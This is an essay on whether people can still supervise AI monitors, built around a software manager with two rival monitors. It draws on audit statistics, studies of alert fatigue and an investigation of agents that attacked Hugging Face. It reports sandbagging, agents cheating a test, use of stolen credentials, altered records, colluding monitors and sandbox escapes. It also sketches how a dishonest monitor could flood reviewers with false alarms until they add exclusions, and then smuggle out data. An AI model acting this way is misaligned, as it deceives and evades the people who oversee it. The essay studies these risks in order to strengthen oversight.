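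The missed sandbagging is more worrying for the manager. If two independent monitors each caught 80 per cent of bad actions, 40 of the 1,000 would get past both, compared with fewer than one if each caught 98 per cent. More would get through if the monitors tended to miss the same actions, as AI systems often do.

Even 80 per cent may be too optimistic when the saboteur is careful. Nearly all the sandbagging in the original dataset, described in METR's *MALT* (2025), came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet following instructions to sabotage its work. A second model then removed any mention of those instructions from its reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that agents might sandbag more subtly. It also found that auditors needed to see an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, probably because much of it leaves no sign in the finished work. Some sandbagging may leave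 no sign in the logs either.

OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a catch rate of 98 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, you would expect that ratio if about 3 per cent of logs contained misconduct. At 1 per cent, there would be about five false alarms for every real catch, and at 0.1 per cent, about 51. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

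### What people do with too many alarms

Security analysts have dealt with this problem for years, though their alarms usually come from fixed rules and not from AI monitors. SANS Institute calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each one ten minutes. In its 2025 survey, two-thirds of security teams could not keep up, and nearly half of all alerts received no investigation. Ten minutes may also be far too little. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* describes a survey of 250 professionals in which the average investigation took 75 minutes. At that rate, the 9,440 disagreements would take about 11,800 hours. (Companies that sell AI products for this work paid for the SANS paper and the survey of 250, so they had an interest in the problem looking bad.)

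Real attacks can be much rarer than the 1 per cent in the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49 per cent of the alerts correctly identified the activity they were designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Security staff questioned by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic likewise attributed most false positives to real events with innocent explanations. AI monitors could produce many disagreements of this kind, since A and B may agree that an agent copied a customer file and differ only on whether it had a good reason to.

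People also tend to get worse at the task. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, cites earlier research showing that human operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. A reviewer who has cleared 240 disagreements in a row may check the next one less carefully.

People eventually silence an alarm that goes off too often. In the survey of 250 professionals, two in five had switched off a detection rule, or considered it, because it produced more alerts than they could handle. A milder step is to add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular harmless cause, such as a backup program. Dhananjeyan and U traced exclusions through nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions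 were still in force three years later. They lasted about as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular technique as when other rules covered it too.

Many of these exclusions were probably sensible when someone added them, but an attacker may be able to meet their conditions. Among exclusions that depended on a file's location or name, 64.1 per cent would cover a program with no special privileges if it used the right file name.

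A dishonest monitor could exploit the same habit. Suppose an agent that wants to smuggle out customer data first makes hundreds of harmless transfers that look suspicious. B flags many of them, A approves them, and reviewers find each time that A was right. After a month the company tells B to stop reporting such transfers. The agent can then send the data, and A will not have lied in any dispute that people checked. Monitor A could also overwhelm reviewers by flagging 15 per cent of good actions instead of 5, which would nearly double disagreements, to about 18,350 a week.

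### Checking a random sample

A company does not have to review every disagreement to find out whether its monitors are doing their job. It can choose actions at random, including ones that both monitors approved, and have people examine those thoroughly. If a share r of all actions are violations, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 0.3 per cent of actions are violations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The result is the same whether the sample comes from a hundred thousand actions or a hundred million, since each action drawn has the same 0.3 per cent chance of being a violation. Reviewing 1,000 actions at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, roughly a tenth of the time needed to review the disagreements.

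Random audits also work when monitors collude. If A and B both approve all 1,000 bad actions, those actions will be among the roughly 90,350 that both monitors approved. A random sample of 1,000 approved actions would contain about 11 of them, while a review of disagreements would find none.

With fewer cases, reviewers can also take longer over each one. If the company spent the full 1,570 hours on 1,000 cases, each would get about 94 minutes. Reviewers could question both monitors about the action, have them debate it, or wait to see what it led to.

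AI auditors can extend the sample, which is the use that Hall and Thompson recommend. Suppose an auditor flags a share f of all actions, and its catch rate c and false-positive rate s are known from labelled cases. The estimated share of bad actions is

(f − s) / (c − s).

In the earlier example, a single honest monitor flags 5.93 per cent of actions, so the estimate is (5.93 − 5)/(98 − 5), or 1 per cent. This is correct even though five in six of the auditor's flags are wrong. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the auditor's rate on the company's own actions were really 5.5 per cent, the same number of flags would mean that fewer than 0.5 per cent of actions were bad. A sample of actions that people have examined themselves is a useful check on the rate.

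Audits may also deter misconduct. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an October 2026 working paper in which Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled an AI agent that can break a rule and try to hide the violation. In their model, even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't learn beforehand which actions the company will audit, and the penalty built into the agent's goals is large enough.

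To deter an agent when the company audits 1 per cent of actions and always recognises a violation, the penalty has to be more than 100 times what the agent gains by breaking the rule. If the agent can hide half of its violations, the penalty has to be more than 200 times the gain. Gans and Holden also found that more frequent audits give the agents that still break the rules a stronger reason to hide it. If a company doubles its audits and finds fewer violations, its agents may therefore be breaking fewer rules or just hiding more of their violations. No penalty is likely to deter a system that expects that nobody will be able to punish it once its plan succeeds.

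The 95 per cent figure assumes that auditors recognise every violation in the sample. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to 78 per cent, and they would need 2,000 cases to bring it back to 95 per cent. If they recognise none, a larger sample only makes them more confident in a false result. Auditors may also wrongly flag good actions. If they did so 1 per cent of the time, they would report about ten false violations in 1,000 cases, alongside about three real ones.

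Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight of agents only to people with the time, training, authority and domain expertise to intervene meaningfully. Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate the need for expertise with a bank whose agents check new customers. When a monitor flags one of the agents' decisions, the reviewer has to tell a defensible judgment from a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. Random sampling reduces the number of experts the bank needs, but if the work is superhuman, there may be no human expert to hire.

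The other limit is that the sample may miss a single catastrophic act, just as hidden tests are unlikely to catch a monitor that lies only once. If one action in ten million is catastrophic, an audit of 1,000 actions has a 0.01 per cent chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the company would have to examine 95 per cent of everything its agents did. Even then, an audit done afterwards would find the act only once the damage had begun.

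A company could therefore keep the stopping rule for the few actions that could do serious, irreversible harm, and rely on random audits for the rest. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend monitoring the riskiest deployments most heavily. If 1,000 of the 100,000 weekly actions were in the high-risk group, and the error rates stayed the same, the monitors would disagree on about 94 of them, which would take about 16 hours to review at ten minutes each. But someone has to sort the actions correctly. Chetan Arora, a software specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring systems are particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm. An agent that copied a customer database one record at a time might never take an action that belonged in the high-risk group.

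## How much do people still supervise when AI systems do the checking?

Stopping rules and random audits work only if someone examines the cases they select, and companies increasingly give that job to AI systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI has an AI model review about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about half an hour. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

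The manager could end up in the same position. Suppose a third AI system reads the reports by A and B and sends the manager a weekly summary. The manager is still officially in charge, but whether anyone is really supervising depends on what would happen if all three systems were wrong.

### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what it is like to depend on AI systems for an account of AI misconduct. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits in July and August 2026, investigating how its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

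The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to isolate them from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with these tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

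The investigators received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). If the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, they would have contained about 975 million words in total. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

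The investigators had AI analysts do most of the reading. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and one copy often directed a hierarchy of others. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, or about $22,000 per investigator per day, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, a thousand pages take about 33 hours to read. One person could barely read that much in six days, and couldn't also read the evidence behind it.

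The investigators spot-checked what they could, but messages and snippets of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context, and the analysts' reports often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators therefore had to defer substantially to the analysts. They did catch some mistakes. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators took some time to notice, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

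The analysts might also have been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model summarising the evidence, had taken part in the attack. Its copies made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI shut down after the incident. The investigators noticed no lying but were not confident they would have detected it. They could not fully rely on the raw evidence either, because agents had altered some of the records.

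### Two reports that were both too mild

During the investigation, two AI analysts disagreed about one of the attackers. This agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear in its write-up that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analyst review the case. It reported that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the attacker might have thought the repository's owner had too.

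So the first opinion was already too mild, and the second was even further from the truth. A judge who assumed that one of the two analysts was right, or who split the difference between them, would have been too lenient. The debate experiments mostly avoided this problem by having one side defend the correct answer, but nobody guarantees that outside an experiment.

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. If both analysts did this, it would have skewed their reports in the same direction. The investigators have no specific evidence that either analyst understated the deception on purpose.

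The investigators could correct both analysts because people need no special expertise to see that using stolen credentials and a misleading description is deceptive. This supports Davidson's view that people can recognise some evidence of plotting. But the investigators still depended on their analysts, because an AI system had first picked the episode out of the transcripts. Checking the analysts' reports could expose a misleading description, but not an episode that every analyst had left out. To find an omitted episode, people have to read raw transcripts that no AI system has chosen for them. The investigators did read some random passages, but these can have covered only a tiny part of the total.

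### Would anyone notice?

A check is effectively unsupervised if people would neither notice nor act on a joint error by the monitors. This test is counterfactual, so a check can be effectively unsupervised even if the monitors have been right every day for five years.

The test also does not depend on how many people are formally involved. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, cites reports of military officers who approved targets proposed by an AI system in as little as twenty seconds. The officers mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target. They might have noticed an error about that characteristic, but the system was effectively unsupervised for most other errors, even though a person approved every target.

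According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight requires people to be able both to monitor a system and to intervene. If the manager learns that A and B both missed a fault but can't remove the update, knowing about the fault doesn't make the company any safer.

People may also be able to notice some joint errors but not others. In the Hugging Face investigation, this seems to vary a great deal with the question.

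| What the AI analysts might all have got wrong | Would the investigators have noticed? |
|---|---|
| When the attack on Hugging Face ended | Yes, because Hugging Face reported when it cut the agents off |
| Whether the transcripts covered most of the attack | Yes, because they traced a random sample of messages |
| What an agent did in an episode described in the report | Sometimes, though they could not verify every episode |
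| How often agents tried to deceive people | Probably not |

The second row is the best evidence that people were still supervising, because the investigators noticed a serious gap in their data, got it fixed and revised their report. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts. The investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to six, still fewer than half. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and a new sample suggested that the agents in it were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message-board activity. But many of the transcripts were incomplete, so the investigators estimated that the set contained a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

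It is easy to check whether a message appears in a transcript, but judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone takes interpretation, and the investigators used AI to search for deception on all three visits. They acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. If every analyst had missed the same kind of deception, the published findings about deception would probably have been the same. That part of the investigation was therefore close to unsupervised in practice, even though the three people running it were suspicious, well informed and free to publish their doubts.

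A company could run the test as a drill. Without telling the manager, it could instruct A and B to approve an update with a planted fault, then see whether anyone notices and how long it takes. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes something similar for AI developers. Independent evaluators would investigate from inside the company whether people would notice if an agent subverted a monitor, and whether the company would disclose it. They would also examine whether monitors cover all internal uses of AI and whether the company has good reason to trust those monitors. Even a successful drill would show only that people notice the kinds of fault testers know how to plant.

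### How much work AI systems already do

The investigators had an unusually large amount to read in very little time, but people inside AI companies are in a similar position every day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter that AISI sent to the British prime minister in November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the research involved AI substantially, though the company had not seen any fully autonomous development of new models. Anthropic based the 26 per cent estimate on ratings from its own models, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

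The same letter's figures for OpenAI show how little time is left for review. At the start of 2026, the average researcher there managed about half a working day's worth of AI work each day, and this later rose to almost six eight-hour days' worth. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only on review would have had two hours for each hour of AI work at the start of the year but would now have about ten minutes, and researchers also have other work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about users of AI agents, which produce a large volume of intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them.

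People could spend those ten minutes well if the AI system showed them what was most worth looking at. But coding agents usually hand over their work with an explanation of what they did and why. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that reviewers tend to go along with that explanation, which makes their review less independent, Help Net Security reports. The manager could reduce this problem by looking at a few of the changes before reading A's or B's explanation of them.

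### Can AI systems judge safety research?

The more research AI systems do, the more it matters whether they can tell good research from bad. This ability is especially hard to check in safety research, because a bad idea may look promising for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better.

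The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements two at a time and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that a researcher was strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these judgments 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 per cent of the pairs, or about 55.

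With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score within about five points of 50 per cent. Almost all the models, including some of the strongest at general tasks, scored within twice that margin, a range that includes 60 per cent. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and newer models scored near chance or below it. These scores are too imprecise to show which model is best or whether the newest ones have got worse, but they give a company little reason to let any of these models choose its safety research unaided.

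A more basic limitation is that the test treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers. A model with better judgment would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers also often disagreed with each other. Their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before discussion, and 68 per cent after discussion when they were strongly confident. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the models had little opportunity to think and could not search the web. More time might have improved the judgments of both the researchers and the models.

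AI systems are improving at some related tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. But if AI systems develop better judgment than the researchers, agreement with people will no longer be a good measure of that judgment, and researchers will need other evidence that a model's unusual choice is wise.

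### Can people keep checking?

The investigators could correct the account of the malicious change because they could read what the agent had done. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined whether people will still have such evidence as AI systems develop. They drew on published research, their own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, universities and non-profits. They concluded that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

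The most useful of these features is chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that current models write out in text. It can reveal, for example, that an agent is cheating or has realised it is being tested. A monitor that sees only actions has much less evidence, unless the actions are obviously incriminating. The report also warns that future systems may store memories as numbers instead of text, or keep learning while in use. In either case, a person reading a transcript might find the important part missing or unreadable.

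In a summary of the report, Taylor and colleagues list more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. They are uncertain about each one but expect the combined effect to weaken oversight. When they call a problem "likely", they mean it has a 55 to 75 per cent chance of reaching the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. The experts disagreed about several important points, such as whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text. Taylor personally considered present oversight "pretty decent".

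Methods that look inside a model might make up for some of this loss. Developers have started to use simple versions to monitor released models, but more advanced ones are not ready for broad safety-critical use. Developers can also train models to report their own misconduct, though it's unclear whether that honesty would carry over to new situations.

Seven months later, some of the expected changes had begun. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives two examples.

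Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes. If the model can plan as well as it does maths, a person who reads its reasoning could miss a much larger piece of planning than before.

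In the second example, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. Even so, the manager should not assume that watching an agent's actions will be enough to catch it.

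AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published with these results in December, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. AISI's letter to the prime minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, was blunter, saying that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter describes a lack of evidence, so the techniques could still turn out to be good enough.

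### The case for deferring to AI systems

People routinely defer to experts whose work they can't follow, and this is usually sensible. A passenger who took over from the pilot would make the flight more dangerous. Human intervention can also make AI systems' decisions worse, so less of it might sometimes mean fewer mistakes. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned a mostly correct AI adviser scored slightly lower than they would have by accepting all its answers.

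AI systems can also check things that people never did. Human auditors usually examine only a sample of an organisation's decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that an AI auditor could examine every decision a government agency makes, compare how different officials treat similar cases, and pass the suspicious ones to people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automation may give researchers more time for oversight, and that AI systems leave more detailed records of their work than people do. A company can record much of what an AI agent does, while human programmers would not accept such close monitoring.

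The Hugging Face investigation supports this view. If the investigators hadn't deferred to GPT-5.6 Sol, they would realistically have had to leave nearly all the transcripts unread. They would have avoided the analysts' biases but known much less about what had happened.

Companies might also build up trust in AI analysts gradually. They could start with incidents small enough for people to read in full, since Wijk and colleagues are more confident in their understanding of simpler incidents that they can investigate by hand. AI analysts could investigate the same incidents, and people could compare the results. If the AI analysts did well, companies could give them slightly larger incidents and keep checking by hand wherever possible. A trusted analyst might then help to check a more capable successor, in a chain of overseers like the one that Engels and colleagues modelled.

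This plan seems good as far as it goes, but whether people should defer depends on why they trust the adviser. They are right to defer to an adviser who is more reliable than they are, provided they have reason to believe this and the reason doesn't come only from the adviser. The passenger has such a reason, because anyone can count plane crashes and accident investigators don't work for the pilot.

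### When independent feedback disappears

Those crash statistics are a form of ground-truth feedback, which the passenger gets without having to trust the pilot. How long monitors could go on being wrong depends on how much of this feedback people have. Let f be the chance that a wrong report comes to light through some source other than the monitors. If this chance is the same for every report and independent of the others, then the average number of wrong reports up to and including the first one that people discover is

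1/f.

If f, the share of wrong reports that come to light, is one in five, people discover the problem after about five wrong reports. If f is one in a thousand, they discover it after a thousand on average, and if f is zero, they never do. A monitor that lied only where f was low could make even more wrong reports than these averages before people noticed.

In the Hugging Face case, f was fairly high for the attack as a whole because it had an outside victim with its own records. An agent that quietly sabotaged a company's safety research might have no such victim. The company would reach a wrong conclusion, perhaps that a certain kind of monitor was reliable. The researchers who read that conclusion might agree with each other only a little more often than those in TASTE did before their discussions.

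Google DeepMind once argued in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that its models were not able to scheme against the company. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers objected that the safety case assumed oversight of AI systems would be at least as good as oversight of employees. They expected AI work to outgrow people's ability to review it, and people to check less as their trust in AI grew. They also pointed out that if AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software that later oversee AI, people can't treat that oversight as independent.

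This could happen without any dishonesty. Help Net Security describes how code, tests and documentation written by agents accumulate in a company's software. Agents consult them for their next task, and human reviewers use them to judge what is normal. If the agents consistently overlook a certain kind of fault, the tests may come to miss it too. The manager would then learn little from a passing test, although it would look like independent evidence.

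Tests of the AI systems themselves can also become less informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. The company now uses AI agents to search for misaligned behaviour in its models, in addition to fixed tests and observations from real use. Its tests are still somewhat informative, since it has found that models that do better on them also tend to do better in real use.

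The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's warning that if AI systems eventually build their own successors without people, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". In that case f would fall as the number of mistakes rose.

For almost every scientific result, there is somebody who could check it and who might gain a reputation by showing that it is wrong. No physicist has checked all of physics, and most accept instruments and results that they couldn't reproduce themselves. A defender of deference could cite this as a precedent, but it works only as long as somebody understands each part and people can find out what that person thinks.

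The Hugging Face transcripts were far too long for three people to review, but someone with enough time and context could probably have understood most of any one of them. The problem was a lack of human time for oversight, which random audits can ease. But random audits would not provide independent feedback on any parts of superhuman work that no person could understand, however much time they had. The case for deferring to AI systems is therefore strongest for work that people could check but don't have time to, and it weakens as more of the work becomes superhuman.

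People can sometimes judge superhuman work by its results. They can see that a patient has recovered, for example, even if no human surgeon understands the operation. This is little help in checking A's report that an update contains no hidden fault, because the first independent evidence of a fault might be the damage it causes.

### If rival AI systems keep each other honest

People might stop supervising and still be safe for a while. Suppose the software company has relied for several years on A and B as rivals, either of which can block an update. Nobody at the company still reads code, and nobody reads more than a few of the monitors' reports. Faulty updates are rarer than they ever were when people did the checking.

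The manager could still cancel the contract with A, change the rules for approving updates or switch both monitors off. Shareholders are in a similar position, since they don't run the company but can replace its directors. However, shareholders can use audited accounts and the share price to decide whether to replace them. A manager with no independent evidence about A and B could replace an honest monitor with a dishonest one and never find out.

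The rivalry would also fail to protect people from harms that neither rival had a reason to prevent. Suppose a series of updates makes the company's software a little faster each time but harder to run without AI systems. Neither A nor B loses anything, so neither objects, and the manager never sees a conflict. After a few years, the manager could in theory still switch the monitors off, but the company would stop working. This could happen even if both monitors answered every question honestly, as long as nobody thought to ask whether the company was becoming dependent on AI systems.

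Collina and colleagues' theorem would apply to the problem if some weighted average of the monitors' aims matched the company's. But developers will keep replacing the monitors, and the new versions' aims may drift. While people supervise, they have some chance of noticing and correcting the drift. Once they stop, they depend on the match continuing and have no way to tell if it ends.

This might still be a comfortable life, like that of McCluskey's cats, and some people might accept it if the AI systems were kind and much better at running things. But people who stopped making decisions could lose the power to change the arrangement if it no longer suited them. They might not notice losing it, because the monitors would still be catching each other's mistakes.

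People could let A and B settle ordinary updates but still decide themselves what the monitors are meant to prevent, who may replace them and when to shut them down. To make those decisions well, they would need some evidence that doesn't pass through either monitor. For now, the manager could have a programmer read ten randomly chosen updates a month before seeing A's and B's assessments of them. The company could also switch off both monitors for a day each year to check that it still can.
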